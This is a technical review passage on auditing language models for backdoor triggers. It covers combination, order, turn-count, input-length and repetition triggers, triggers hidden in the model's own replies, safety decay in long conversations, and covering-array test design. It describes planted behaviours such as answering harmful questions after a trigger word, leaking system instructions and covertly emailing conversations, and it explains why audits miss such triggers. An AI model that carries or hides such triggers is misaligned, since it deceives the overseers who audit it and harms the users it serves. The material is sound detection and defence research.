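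An auditor who watches every action needs less of the trigger to appear than these figures suggest. The first part alone made the text agents take a first wrong step in 99% to 100% of runs. When the next part did not appear, the agents usually went back and returned to the user's task. An auditor would see this unexplained detour in the action log, but might miss it by grading only the final purchase. Overall performance did not reveal the backdoor either. AgentLM-7B completed 68% of ordinary shopping tasks with the backdoor, compared with 56% after training on clean examples alone.

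Adding parts to a trigger also makes accidental discovery less likely. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, studied triggers of one to five ordinary words in any position, and report that longer combinations caused fewer false activations and worked more reliably. The words in each trigger came from one subject and tend to occur together in real queries, so each added word should reduce accidental activation less than an unrelated word would.

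Combination triggers are now a standard category in backdoor research. *LoRAScan* (2026), a paper on detecting backdoors in small add-ons to language models, distinguishes them from sets of triggers that each work alone. Adding alternative triggers raises the trigger rate ε, which gives an auditor more chances to find one, while requiring more parts lowers it. Other recent designs combine a word or topic with a turn number, as in *Turn-Based Structural Triggers* (2026), or with the length of the input, as in *MetaBackdoor* (2026).

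### What partial activation is worth to an auditor

An auditor can find a leaky trigger one feature at a time, but not a strict one, which fires only when all its features are present. If three features from a list of 100 candidates form a strict trigger, the auditor has to find the right triple among 161,700. Compact test sets can cover all the triples with far fewer prompts, but each prompt has to combine features.

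If one of the three features activates the behaviour by itself 44% of the time, as in the leaky Llama-3-8B version, six prompts containing it have about a 97% chance of exposing the behaviour. Testing all 100 candidates this way takes 600 prompts. If the feature activates the behaviour only 5% of the time, the auditor needs about 59 prompts per candidate for a 95% chance, or 5,900 in total. At 1%, the same chance requires about 30,000 prompts in total.

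These totals assume that the behaviour never occurs without the trigger, but many planted behaviours, such as a wrong label or an unnecessary refusal, also occur as ordinary errors. If the normal error rate is 2% and the leaking feature raises it to 3%, the auditor needs roughly 1,700 prompts per candidate for an 80% chance of noticing the rise. The whole list then takes 170,000 prompts, slightly more than testing every triple once. A leak therefore helps most when it is large compared with the normal error rate, or when the behaviour is so strange that the auditor would notice a single case.

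Once an auditor has found one part of the trigger and keeps it fixed, they can detect the remaining parts by the increase in activation rate. In the leaky Llama-3-8B version, adding the second part raised the rate from 44% to 65%. An auditor needs about 80 prompts with the second part and 80 without it to detect a difference of that size reliably.

An auditor does not know in advance whether a trigger is strict. A clean result from testing features one at a time is evidence against single-feature triggers and leaky combinations, but very weak evidence against strict combinations. The feature list also has to record where a feature appears. For the strict LLaMA-7B backdoor, "this word in the instruction" was a different feature from "this word in the text", and tests based on a list that merged the two might never have produced the trigger.

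### Whether the order of the parts matters

Tong and colleagues conclude that the position of the parts makes no difference to whether the trigger works. They tested this by rearranging the parts in Mistral-7B, using three kinds of trigger and three versions of each. The ranges below show the activation rates across the three versions:

| Kind of trigger | Original order | Parts swapped | Second part one turn later | First part once | First part twice |
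|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare tokens | 96–99% | 70–85% | 65–68% | 1–5% | 19–74% |
| Speakers' names | 85–98% | 86–98% | 51–60% | 2–11% | under 0.3% |
| Strings found by optimisation | 79–100% | 79–100% | 12–76% | 0–1.5% | 6–76% |

Swapping the two parts changed the rate by about one percentage point or less for names and optimised strings, but lowered it by 11 to 29 points for rare tokens. Moving the second part to the third message lowered the rate in every case, once from 99.7% to 12%. The rate thus depended less on which part came first than on the distance between them, so the conclusion that position does not matter is too strong. An auditor who has the right two parts but spaces them differently could still miss the behaviour.

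The last two columns suggest an easy extra test, which is to repeat a suspicious phrase that has no effect the first time. For rare tokens and optimised strings, sending the first part in two successive messages activated the behaviour in 6% to 76% of conversations, although sending it once almost never did. Repetition would not have helped with names, where it produced almost no activations.

Kulumba and colleagues found a similar tolerance for reordering in Gaperon-8B, whose three-word Latin trigger became clearly weaker only when the words were in reverse order. The average activation rate over all six orders is 92%, so an auditor who inserted the words in random order would activate the trigger almost as often as with the original order. If only the original order worked, random ordering would succeed about 16% of the time.

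Gaperon-8B reads the three trigger words as nine tokens. For the non-triggering control in this study, the researchers shuffled these tokens across word boundaries, which broke up the words themselves rather than just changing their order. The model then preferred French for 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact trigger. This shows that the model needs the words to be spelled correctly, but not that they have to come in a particular order, let alone that a model would notice the order of two events in a conversation.

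Measurements inside Gaperon-8B suggest why word order matters so little. The early layers seem to assemble each word from its tokens, which must be in the correct order, and then add the three words' contributions into a sum that is the same whatever the order of the words. The researchers suspect that complete reversal puts the words in positions that conflict with how later parts of the model process them.

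The results from Huang and colleagues are more mixed. When the two words were swapped, their looser backdoors still worked 58% to 94% of the time. The second word alone, placed in the instruction where it did not belong, produced almost exactly the same rates. The swapped prompts worked because they contained that word, so they don't test whether order matters.

Other results in the same paper, however, show that a model can become sensitive to arrangement without being specifically trained to, at least when the prompt has clearly labelled parts. Three versions of intermediate strictness responded to the complete trigger at least 99.9% of the time and mostly ignored single words. They responded to swapped words only 3% to 9% of the time, although nothing in their training had ruled out that arrangement. When both words were in the same part of the prompt, the rate rose to 23% to 54%.

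Qiu and colleagues also trained their shopping agents to ignore parts of the trigger that appeared out of sequence, but the reported tests leave parts out and never present a complete set in the wrong order. The near-zero rates for incomplete chains therefore do not measure how strictly the agents require the right order. Outside language models, *Plan2Cleanse* (2026) deals with game-playing agents that start to lose after an opponent makes a particular series of moves. Standard evaluation misses this behaviour because an opponent is unlikely to make those moves by chance.

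Language models seem to learn which parts belong to a trigger more readily than they learn the order of those parts, unless their training specifically teaches the order. The evidence is thin. The tests that rearranged a complete trigger used Gaperon-8B, Mistral-7B and LLaMA-7B, with triggers made of two or three words or short strings. None tested events whose order changes what the conversation means, such as a refund request followed by a mention of a lawyer.

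An auditor should therefore not assume that testing one order covers the others. Testing both orders of two features doubles the number of prompts, and testing all orders of three multiplies it by six, though test sets designed to cover short sequences can reduce that number. If the auditor can test only one order per combination, choosing it at random is safer than always putting the features in the same order, which could make it impossible to activate a trigger that requires a different order.

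### Triggers in the model's own replies

An auditor who sends the same user messages in every run can still test different conditions each time, because in a conversation of several turns the model's earlier replies are also part of the input, and they can vary. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that depend on these replies. The trigger was the word "dormant" in the model's previous answer. If the user then asked a harmful question, the model answered it instead of refusing.

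The team tested versions of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and DeepSeek-R1 with harmless opening questions on subjects where the word might come up. Depending on the model and the version of the backdoor, the word appeared in 22% to 65% of first answers. The model answered the harmful question 84% to 100% of the time when the word had appeared, and refused 83% to 100% of the time when it had not. The user's messages never contained the trigger, so an auditor who searched them for suspicious words would not have found it.

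The trigger condition can therefore be met in one run and not in the next, even when the prompts are identical. Suppose the model's answer to an opening question contains the word 22% of the time. A single run misses it 78% of the time, but the chance that 13 runs all miss it is about 4%. Repeating a prompt adds little when the trigger is in the user's message, but here each run produces a new first answer, which is another chance to satisfy the trigger. If a multi-turn audit fails once and passes when repeated, the auditor should compare the model's earlier replies in the two runs before dismissing the failure as random.

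This trigger is rare in ordinary conversations. Zhang and colleagues counted the word in three public collections of chats and found it in about one exchange in 520 in WildChat, one in 1,800 in UltraChat and one in 5,000 in ChatAlpaca. The choice of test data can therefore change an auditor's chance of encountering the word by a factor of nearly ten. The trigger also requires a harmful question in the next exchange. If such a question followed 1% of WildChat exchanges, whether or not they contained the word, an audit would need about 155,000 pairs of consecutive exchanges for a 95% chance of including the trigger.

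Replaying recorded conversations can underestimate how often a trigger occurs in deployment. In OpenAI's deployment simulations, the audited model writes one new reply to a conversation whose earlier replies came from an older model. Those earlier replies contain the trigger word as often as the older model used it, which may be less often than the audited model would. To avoid this, the auditor has to let the audited model write all the replies, which takes more computing power and requires a way to produce suitable user messages.

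An auditor who can edit the conversation history can test more directly by keeping the user's messages the same and changing one word in the model's earlier answer. Zhang and colleagues did this to study the backdoor inside Llama-2-7B. They compared histories containing "dormant" with otherwise identical ones containing a neutral word such as "serene", and in 95 of 100 pairs the trigger word weakened the internal signal associated with refusal. An auditor without access to the model's internals can compare its replies instead. Either way, the auditor needs an interface that accepts edited model replies and a suspicion about which word to change. The experiments placed the word in the answer directly before the harmful question, so how long its effect lasts in a longer conversation is unknown.

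## Triggers that depend on turns, repetition or length

Some backdoors activate once a conversation reaches a certain turn or the input reaches a certain length, whatever the messages say, so every message in a failing test can be ordinary. An auditor will usually activate such a backdoor within a few attempts if the inputs are long enough, but may never do so with only short ones. Safeguards can also fail late in a conversation without any tampering, and the evidence for this comes from both commercial chatbots and experiments.

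### Behaviour that starts at a certain turn

*Turn-Based Structural Triggers* reports tests of a backdoor that depends only on the number of turns, where a turn is one user message and the reply to it. The tests used versions of Llama-2, Qwen3, Mistral and DeepSeek-R1 with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Each model was meant to answer normally for eight turns, then include the same irrelevant sentence in every later reply. In test conversations of 2 to 15 turns, the sentence appeared in 98.10% of replies from the ninth turn onward, averaged over the four models. It was absent from 99.96% of earlier replies.

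Standard tests gave little sign of the backdoor. Scores on MMLU, a benchmark of separate exam questions, changed by −1.1 to +2.3 percentage points. Scores on MT-Bench, which rates the quality of conversations, fell by about 5% on average. A nine-turn conversation would almost certainly expose the behaviour, but a test made of single questions never reaches the ninth turn.

An audit of shorter conversations could find this backdoor by accident, because it occasionally activated too early. On two collections of conversations that differed from the training data, the planted sentence appeared in about 1% of replies before the ninth turn, ranging from 0.2% for the DeepSeek model to 1.8% for Mistral. At 1%, an auditor who grades 300 early replies has a 95% chance of seeing the planted sentence at least once. On conversations like those in training, the rate was 0.04%, and the auditor would need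 to grade about 7,500 replies to have the same chance. From the ninth turn on, the backdoor activated somewhat less reliably on the unfamiliar conversations, at 91.7%.

A fixed, irrelevant sentence is easy to notice. In another version, the models gave relevant but single-sentence answers from the ninth turn on. GPT-4 rated these answers between 4.6 and 5.1 out of 10, 1.9 to 3.3 points below the clean models' answers at the same turns. Before the ninth turn, the ratings differed by at most about 0.4 points. A grader who sees one such reply might accept it as brief, but an auditor who plots reply length or rating against turn number would see a sudden drop.

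The researchers also tested backdoors that activate every two, three or four turns. Even a four-turn conversation should expose these if the auditor grades every reply, not just the last one.

### Turns and length are different conditions

Later turns come with more text, so a backdoor that seems to depend on the turn number might really depend on length. To separate the two, the researchers gave the DeepSeek model ready-made conversation histories of different sizes:

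| Turn | Average length in tokens | Replies with the planted behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,842 | 96.9% |
| 9 | 2,975 | 98.6% |
| 9 | 3,885 | 97.0% |
| 8 | 3,842 | 0.16% |

The model answered the eighth-turn inputs normally, even though they were more than twice as long as the shortest ninth-turn inputs. Within this range, the model was therefore responding to the turn number, not the amount of text. The researchers ran this control on only one of the four models.

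This result means that testing for turn-count triggers takes little compute. The shortest ninth-turn inputs contained only about 200 tokens per turn, so an auditor who can supply the conversation history can fill it with brief exchanges and have the model write only the final reply. Reaching turn 50 would take about 10,000 tokens. Brief exchanges are less useful against a trigger that depends on length, so a test set needs some conversations with many short turns and some with a lot of text in few turns.

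A model has to infer the turn number from the text of the conversation. Chat software combines the messages into one long text, with markers showing who is speaking and where each message ends, and the backdoored models had learned to use this structure. When the researchers replaced the speaker labels with generic ones, the backdoor still activated 86% of the time in the Llama model and at least 98% in the others. Rewriting the whole conversation in an unfamiliar format, with different labels, separators and message boundaries, reduced the average activation rate to 4.6%.

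That rewriting is too damaging to serve as a defence. When the researchers applied it to every input, MMLU scores fell by 45.9% in the backdoored models and by 47.4% in the clean ones. But auditors may make a similar change by accident, since they sometimes assemble conversations with their own software or paste a transcript into a single message. If the result differs enough from the format the model receives in deployment, the audit could suppress the trigger and pass the model. Auditors should therefore use the model's own chat format and check the exact text that reaches it.

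Changing the wording of the messages made almost no difference. Deleting unusual words, or translating the user's messages into another language and back, left activation at about 95% or higher. An auditor who varies only the content of a conversation is therefore changing something that barely affects this trigger.

### Triggers based on the length of the input

The backdoors in *MetaBackdoor* depend on the number of tokens in the input. If L(x) is that number, the study covers three kinds of condition:

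- exact: L(x) = τ;
- band: τ₁ ≤ L(x) ≤ τ₂;
- threshold: L(x) ≥ τ.

The main experiments used four models with roughly 4 to 7 billion parameters, which sorted news articles by topic. The backdoor was meant to make a model choose the same topic whenever the length condition was met. Qwen3 and Phi-4-mini did so 100% of the time for all three kinds of trigger. Gemma-3-4B did so 96.9% of the time at an exact length and 99.5% of the time above a threshold. The rate was above 96% for every other combination of model and trigger, including those for the fourth model, Olmo-3. Results were similar for Gemma models from 270 million to 12 billion parameters.

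Accuracy on other inputs barely changed. The Gemma-3-4B model with the exact-length trigger classified 91.0% of them correctly, compared with 91.7% for the clean model. An auditor who looks only at overall accuracy can miss the problem even when the test set includes triggered inputs. Suppose 2% of the test articles are longer than the threshold, and accuracy on them falls from 92% to 25% because the model assigns them all the same topic out of four. Overall accuracy then drops by only 1.3 points. Breaking the results down by length would reveal the failure.

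The thresholds were also low. One was 90 tokens, or roughly 70 English words, which many ordinary prompts exceed. Inputs that activate such triggers are rare only in tests that use very short inputs. Inputs that match an exact-length trigger are much rarer. If input lengths are spread evenly between 1 and 1,000 tokens, only one input in 1,000 has any particular length, so random sampling is a slow way to find the trigger.

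An auditor must also include every token that counts towards the threshold. In this study, L(x) covers the complete formatted input, so long system instructions can put an input over the threshold even when the user's message is short. A model can therefore pass an audit that uses brief system instructions and then misbehave in a product whose instructions run to several pages, even if the user messages are identical.

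Ordinary conversation can produce the necessary length too. In one experiment, the planted behaviour was an unrequested command to email the conversation to someone else. It appeared in 1% of 100 conversations shorter than 500 tokens, 37% of 46 conversations between 500 and 700 tokens, and 78% of 32 longer ones. At the last rate, an auditor who runs two conversations of that length has a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour. Audits should also record tokens as well as turns, since users who write long messages can pass 700 tokens in a few turns.

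Further training can make a backdoor less reliable, so auditors need more tests even at the right length. The researchers trained one model to reveal its system instructions above a certain length, then retrained it on an unrelated task, and the backdoor's activation rate fell to about 40%. At that rate, an auditor testing the right length would need six attempts for a 95% chance of triggering the backdoor at least once, so one normal reply is not enough to clear a length.

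### What the model treats as length

A long input normally contains many tokens, its last token has a high position number, and its first and last tokens are far apart. An experimenter with access to the model's internals can separate these three properties. *MetaBackdoor* did this with a Gemma-3-4B model whose trigger was an input length of at least 90 tokens.

The team took inputs of 30 to 60 tokens and changed only the position numbers the model received. With normal positions, the model chose the planted topic 24.2% of the time, which was that topic's share of the articles. Adding 40 or 80 to every position number left this rate unchanged. Doubling the gaps between neighbouring positions raised it to 81.7%, and tripling them raised it to 100%.

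These rates fit the threshold of 90 positions. Doubling the gaps makes the inputs span about 60 to 120 positions, so only the longer ones pass 90, while tripling takes nearly all of them past it. In a separate test, the team added 50 filler tokens that the model was set to ignore. The planted topic's rate stayed at 26.7%, compared with 100% for real articles of 100 tokens. The model was therefore using the distances between the tokens it processed, not the physical size of the input or the absolute position numbers.

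An auditor with access to the weights can probe for length triggers without writing long inputs, by stretching the token positions of short ones. The auditor should run the same test on a comparable clean model, since unusual positions might disturb that model too. An auditor who can only send prompts has to lengthen the input with real text.

### Activation near the target length

Length triggers were somewhat imprecise. Exact-length backdoors sometimes activated when the input was one token too long or too short. In the experiment where the model revealed its system instructions, the intended threshold was 64 tokens, but the behaviour appeared in 15% of tests at 60 tokens, 35% at 61, 55% at 63, 75% at 65 and 100% at 67.

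The likely reason is that these models convert position numbers into signals that change smoothly from one position to the next, so an input of 63 tokens looks very similar to one of 64. A model that learns to respond to one length then also responds somewhat to nearby lengths. This spread was much narrower for some backdoors than for others.

An auditor can use the spread by testing lengths in steps. Suppose the trigger is an exact length between 1 and 3,000 tokens, and the auditor tests every third length once. Without any spread, these 1,000 tests would have a one-in-three chance of including the right length. If the backdoor always activates at the exact length and half the time at each of the two neighbouring lengths, the chance of finding it rises to two-thirds. To be nearly certain, the auditor still has to test every length or repeat each test several times.

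Other length triggers allow much larger steps. For a band 20 tokens wide, steps of 20 are enough, or 150 tests up to 3,000 tokens. For a threshold, the auditor can start with a few inputs at the maximum length, which cover every lower value. If one of them activates the trigger, halving the range about nine times narrows the boundary from 3,000 tokens to fewer than ten. The auditor should repeat the test a few times at each point, because activation near the boundary is partly random.

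A growing conversation passes through every turn number in order, but it skips most lengths because each turn may add 200 tokens or more. If each turn adds 200 tokens, the conversation has only about a 10% chance of landing in a particular 20-token band. It therefore doesn't replace a sweep over lengths, which requires the auditor to vary the amount of text within a turn.

Testing tools can change an input's length without the auditor intending it. STRIP, an older method for detecting backdoors, mixes each input with unrelated text and checks whether the model's answers remain suspiciously uniform. In the *MetaBackdoor* tests, the added text was about 60 tokens long. STRIP clearly detected a trigger with a 90-token threshold when the original inputs had 65 to 70 tokens, because the mixed inputs were well above that threshold. When the originals had 25 to 34 tokens, it detected almost nothing.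 If a trigger requires an exact length or a range of lengths, the added text could also make the input too long to activate it.

The researchers recommend a more deliberate version of the same test, in which the auditor compares inputs with similar meanings and controlled lengths and looks for abrupt changes in behaviour. Keeping the meaning similar matters because a longer prompt usually contains a more complicated request, which can change the reply for legitimate reasons.

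### Counts combined with a word

Both studies also combined their trigger with the meaningless word "cf". The turn-count models activated only if the word appeared in the current message and the conversation had reached the ninth turn. The four models gave the planted reply 95.6% to 98.7% of the time when both conditions were met and at most 0.02% of the time otherwise, so testing either condition alone would almost never have produced it.

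In one version of the backdoor that required both "cf" and a minimum input length, the model started to respond to the word in inputs that were too short, much as some of the two-word backdoors responded to one of their words alone. In another version, the response rate stayed close to that of a clean model until the input was long enough. An auditor therefore cannot rely on short tests containing "cf" to reveal the backdoor.

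Finding a trigger that combines a word with a turn threshold does not necessarily take more tests than finding the word alone, though each test is longer. An auditor with 1,000 candidate words can place each one in the last message of a long conversation, and all 1,000 tests will satisfy any turn threshold below that depth. A trigger that requires an exact turn or length takes many more tests, because the auditor has to try each word at each value. With 1,000 words and 50 possible turns, that comes to 50,000 combinations.

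### How well models can count

A backdoor could also activate after a word has appeared a certain number of times. No published study seems to have tested such a trigger. The closest evidence comes from Tong and colleagues, whose two-part triggers sometimes worked when the user sent the first part twice. Research on counting gives some idea of which repetition triggers a model could respond to reliably.

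Dai and Fan (2026), in *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, asked 205 models how many identical items a list contained. They define a model's counting capacity as the longest list it counts correctly more than half the time. The median capacity was 50 items, and the highest was 627. Models usually counted almost perfectly up to their limit and then failed abruptly. In a typical case, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 20% as the list grew by about a tenth of the model's capacity.

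The limit depended on the items as well as the model. One leading model counted up to 89 letters when commas separated them, but only up to 19 when the separator was a section sign (§). Across 77 models that can work with or without reasoning, the median change in counting capacity with reasoning was zero, although reasoning used a median of 224 times as many output tokens.

Counting one word in a conversation is harder than counting items in a uniform list, because the model has to ignore everything else. Dai and Fan tested this on six open-weight models by mixing the target items with others. The models gave the exact number only 10% to 48% of the time, even at counts they handled easily in uniform lists. A simple statistical readout of their internal activity recovered the count to within one item more often than the models stated it exactly, so the activity still contains approximate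 information about quantity when exact counting fails.

Models can also count roughly to higher numbers than they can count exactly. Dai and Fan's *Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability*, an earlier version of the paper, used a measure called Stable Counting Capacity, which allowed an average error of up to 5%. By that measure, the best model could count up to 416 matching records mixed with non-matching ones. Beyond their limits, models often guessed round numbers, most commonly 500.

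These results suggest that a model would have difficulty responding only to the 80th mention of a word. A threshold such as "at least 80 mentions" is much more plausible, because miscounting by a few makes little difference when the conversation contains 120. A trigger based on a low exact count is also plausible, since the turn-count models distinguished the eighth turn from the ninth almost perfectly, although turns have clear markers around them and repeated words do not.

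The evidence is indirect. The models in the counting studies had to state a number, and a model trained to react to one particular number might do better. The accuracy of the exact-length backdoors is also a poor guide to how well a model would detect repetition, because a model receives position information with every token but has to compute how often a word has appeared. Dai and Fan found that the models represent the count of a target item and the total length along almost independent directions in their internal activity.

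An auditor can cover many repetition triggers with one conversation. If the user mentions a word once per turn for 50 turns and the auditor grades every reply, the conversation tests every count from 1 to 50, whether the trigger is an exact count or a threshold. Several candidate words can share a conversation, so testing 1,000 candidates in groups of ten takes 100 conversations. If a reply fails, the auditor has to repeat that conversation without the candidate words, because the cause could be the turn number, the length or the repetition. People who test circuits face a similar problem with hidden counters that stay inactive until enough events have occurred.

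### Long conversations with commercial chatbots

Behaviour that depends on the length of a conversation can also arise without an attacker. An early example is the chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. According to Engadget's *Microsoft limits Bing conversations to prevent disturbing chatbot responses*, the chatbot told one user that they were not happily married and did not love their spouse. In another conversation, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and called the user "wrong, confused, and rude".

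Microsoft responded by limiting users to five turns per session and 50 per day. Its post announcing the limits, *The new Bing & Edge*, said that the vast majority of users found their answers within five turns and that about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages. A follow-up a few days later, *The new Bing and Edge increasing limits on chat sessions*, described the problem as a handful of cases and said that internal testing would not typically find such long and intricate sessions.

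Conversations of that length were not especially rare, and a random sample of a few hundred would probably have included some. The bigger problem was that internal tests did not usually run that long. Short tests would have missed a problem that took 15 questions to develop, and even one long test might not have caught it, since most long sessions may have gone well. The five-turn limit reduced the risk by keeping ordinary use within the range where the chatbot had worked reliably.

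Later models continued to have difficulty in long conversations. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may weaken as a conversation grows. In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT correctly recommends a suicide hotline when a user first mentions suicidal thoughts, but after many messages gives an answer that violates its safeguards. A test of only the first reply would record a success. The statement gave no failure rate or number of messages at which problems begin.

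OpenAI later reported that an updated version of GPT-5 was more than 95% reliable in long and difficult conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. In May 2026, OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* announced further updates for risks that emerge over time. If the tests are long enough, an auditor does not need a large sample to find failures that occur in 5% of conversations.

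### Experiments with persistent users

Controlled experiments show how far a good first reply can be from the replies that follow. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, tested three open-weight models with two harmful requests, one for specialised medical advice and one for information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a safety classifier labelled every reply. The table shows the share of replies that the classifier labelled safe:

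| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

A single-question test of the weapons request would have given all three models a perfect score. By the 51st reply, the models answered safely less than half the time. About 70% of the decline had happened by the sixth reply, so an audit can reveal this weakness in fewer than 50 turns. However, a short audit will underestimate how severe the weakness becomes.

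The user was hostile throughout, so the experiment does not show that length alone caused the decline. The most recent message was probably not the whole cause either, because later in the conversations the model's replies kept getting worse even as the classifier labelled more of the user's messages safe. Salmani and Lewis suggest that earlier requests and concessions in the conversation history make further unsafe replies more likely. They also caution that a message labelled safe can still pursue the original request indirectly. To isolate the effect of length, an auditor could make the same request for the first time after 5, 20 and 50 turns of unrelated conversation.

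The user's strategy strongly affects how soon a failure occurs. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini-2.5-Flash and Grok-3 with 50 simulated patients in conversations of up to 20 turns. They looked for replies that crossed a professional boundary, for instance by promising that the patient would definitely be fine. On average, the first violation came at turn 9.21 when the patient followed a fixed script and at turn 4.64 when the patient adapted to the model's replies. The share of conversations with a violation was similar in both cases.

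An auditor who stops after five turns would therefore miss many more of these failures with a fixed script than with an adaptive user. The average of 9.21 partly reflects the scripts, which began with everyday subjects and became more demanding later. A script that reached the difficult subjects earlier might have produced violations earlier. The turn number of a failure means little without a record of what the user had said by then.

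Some failures appear just one turn after a standard test would end. *TAF-MED* (2026) used 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they intended to treat themselves. Models gave unsafe medical guidance in 26.4% of first replies, 63.0% of second replies and 53.1% of third. Of the conversations that began with a safe reply, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. Grading only the final reply would also have missed some failures, because 71.6% of conversations contained unsafe guidance at some point.

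A failure that seems to depend on the number of turns can also depend on a combination of details spread across several messages. In *TherapyProbe* (2026), three mental health chatbots passed tests in which a user stated a crisis directly, but all three failed when the user revealed suicidal thoughts indirectly over several turns. All six models in a follow-up test failed in the same way. An auditor would not have found this failure by adding turns to a conversation in which the user states the crisis openly at the start.

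### Length without a persistent user

Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating length in *When Refusals Fail*. They gave AI agents harmful tasks and added up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text, with no user applying pressure. When random text followed the task, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to nearly 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell from about 80%. The paper's summary gives Grok's final rate as roughly 10%, but its results give it as half the original level. GPT-5 refused most of the harmful tasks at every length.

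An agent could refuse less often without doing more harm, because long inputs could also make it less able to complete tasks. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, and GPT-4.1-nano's score on them had fallen from 80% to 40%. Some of GPT-4.1-nano's additional refusals may also have had little to do with safety. An auditor who tests long inputs should therefore include harmless tasks of the same length, to distinguish a change in the model's caution from a general loss of ability.

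These shifts complicate the search for planted length triggers, because untampered models also behave differently on very long inputs. Scale helps to distinguish the two, since the planted triggers in *MetaBackdoor* took effect within a few tokens, whereas the refusal rates in this experiment changed over tens of thousands. Adding coherent text disrupted GPT-4.1-nano less than adding random tokens did, and added text disrupted both GPT-4.1-nano and Grok 4 Fast less when it came before the task than after it.

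Testing only the longest input is also unreliable when the auditor doesn't know how the model's behaviour changes with length. GPT-4.1-nano refused less often at 800,000 tokens than at 200,000, so its refusal rate peaked before 800,000. A single test at the maximum length covers every planted threshold below it, but the auditor needs to test several lengths to find unplanned failures.

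## Testing every small combination with covering arrays

An auditor who can list the features that might matter can test them together deliberately instead of waiting for them to occur together by chance. Software testers do this for programs that fail only under certain combinations of settings. Their test sets contain every small combination at least once, and can be surprisingly small. The method reliably finds a hidden trigger in a language model only if the trigger's features are on the auditor's list and the trigger does not need too many of them.

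### Factors, values and coverage

A factor is a property of the input that the tester can set, and its values are the settings the tester chooses for it. In an audit of a language model, one factor might be the language of the prompt, with the values English, Spanish and Hindi. Another might be whether the prompt has an attachment. Each test sets every factor to one of its values.

The t-way coverage of a test set is the share of all combinations of t values that it contains. Cody, Lanus and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing*, define it as

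CC_t(D) = |D_t| / |U_t|,

where D_t is the set of t-way combinations in the test set D, and U_t is the set of all valid ones. A covering array of strength t is a test set with 100% t-way coverage. Whichever t factors the tester picks, every combination of their values appears in at least one test.

Three yes-or-no factors allow eight different tests, but four are enough to cover all pairs:

| Test | In Spanish | Medical question | Spreadsheet attached |
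|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | no |
| 2 | no | yes | yes |
| 3 | yes | no | yes |
| 4 | yes | yes | no |

The tests are all the combinations in which an even number of the three features are present. Once two features are set, only one setting of the third keeps the number even, so each pair of settings appears in exactly one test. There are 12 such pairs and each test contains three, so covering them all takes at least four tests.

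These four tests cover only half of the eight triples and omit the one with all three features. An auditor who used only these tests would never activate a strict trigger that needs a medical question in Spanish with a spreadsheet. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* gives the same warning for combinations of operating system, processor and network protocol. Covering all triples of three factors takes all eight tests, and covering arrays save tests only when there are more factors than t.

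### Why more factors cost little and a higher t costs a lot

The number of tests needed to cover every t-way combination of n factors with v values each grows roughly in proportion to v^t × log n, according to Kuhn, Lei and Kacker (2008), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*. This is because each test covers many combinations at once. A test with randomly chosen values contains any given t-way combination with probability 1/v^t, so on average it covers 1/v^t of the combinations still missing. At least one possible test must do as well as this average, so a tester who always picks the best next test covers at least 1/v^t of the missing combinations each time.

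For triples of yes-or-no factors, each test removes at least an eighth of the remaining list. Doubling the number of factors makes the list about eight times as long, but only about 16 more tests are needed to bring it back to its former length. Raising t also lengthens the list, and it reduces the share that each test removes.

*A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) lists the smallest known sizes for these arrays. For ten yes-or-no factors, 6 tests cover all pairs, 12 cover all triples and 24 cover all sets of four. For sets of six, the minimum is between 96 and 116. By the survey's exact formula for pairs, 8 tests are enough for up to 35 factors and 10 tests for up to 126.

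Raising t adds even more tests when factors have more values. In an example from Kuhn and colleagues, 20 factors with five values each take 444 tests for triples and 3,019 for sets of four. Adding ten more factors raises the number for sets of four only to 3,749.

### Covering the order of events

An ordinary covering array ignores order, so its tests can include both parts of an order trigger but always in the wrong order. Kuhn, Higdon and colleagues (2012) introduced sequence covering arrays to deal with this in *Combinatorial Methods for Event Sequence Testing*. Each test is an ordering of all the events, and every possible order of any t events appears in at least one test, possibly with other events in between.

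Two tests are always enough to cover both orders of every pair of events, if the second test reverses the order of the first. Suppose the events in a chat are a refund request (A), a mention of a lawyer (B), a file upload (C) and a change of language (D). The conversations ABCD and DCBA cover all 12 ordered pairs. Covering every order of any three events takes six of the 24 possible conversations, for example ADBC, BACD, BDCA, CABD, CDBA and DACB. At least six are needed because three events have six orders and each conversation contains only one of them.

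The library in NIST's *Testing Event Sequences* shows how slowly these arrays grow:

| Events | Tests for every order of 3 | Tests for every order of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 29 |
| 10 | 14 | 72 |
| 20 | 22 | 134 |
| 50 | 34 | 214 |

Ten events have 3.6 million possible orders, but 14 tests can cover every order of any three of them. Randomly ordered conversations also work fairly well, since about 62 of them have a 99% chance of covering all the same three-event orders.

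The 2012 paper also describes a test of a mission-critical system in which operators connected several devices to a laptop. The testers covered every order of any three events and found several errors that no pair of events could explain, so a two-test array would have missed them. Half of the 12 tests originally generated were impossible because they ran a scan before opening the application, so the testers had to rearrange or replace them. Conversations have similar restrictions, since a user cannot ask about a file before uploading it.

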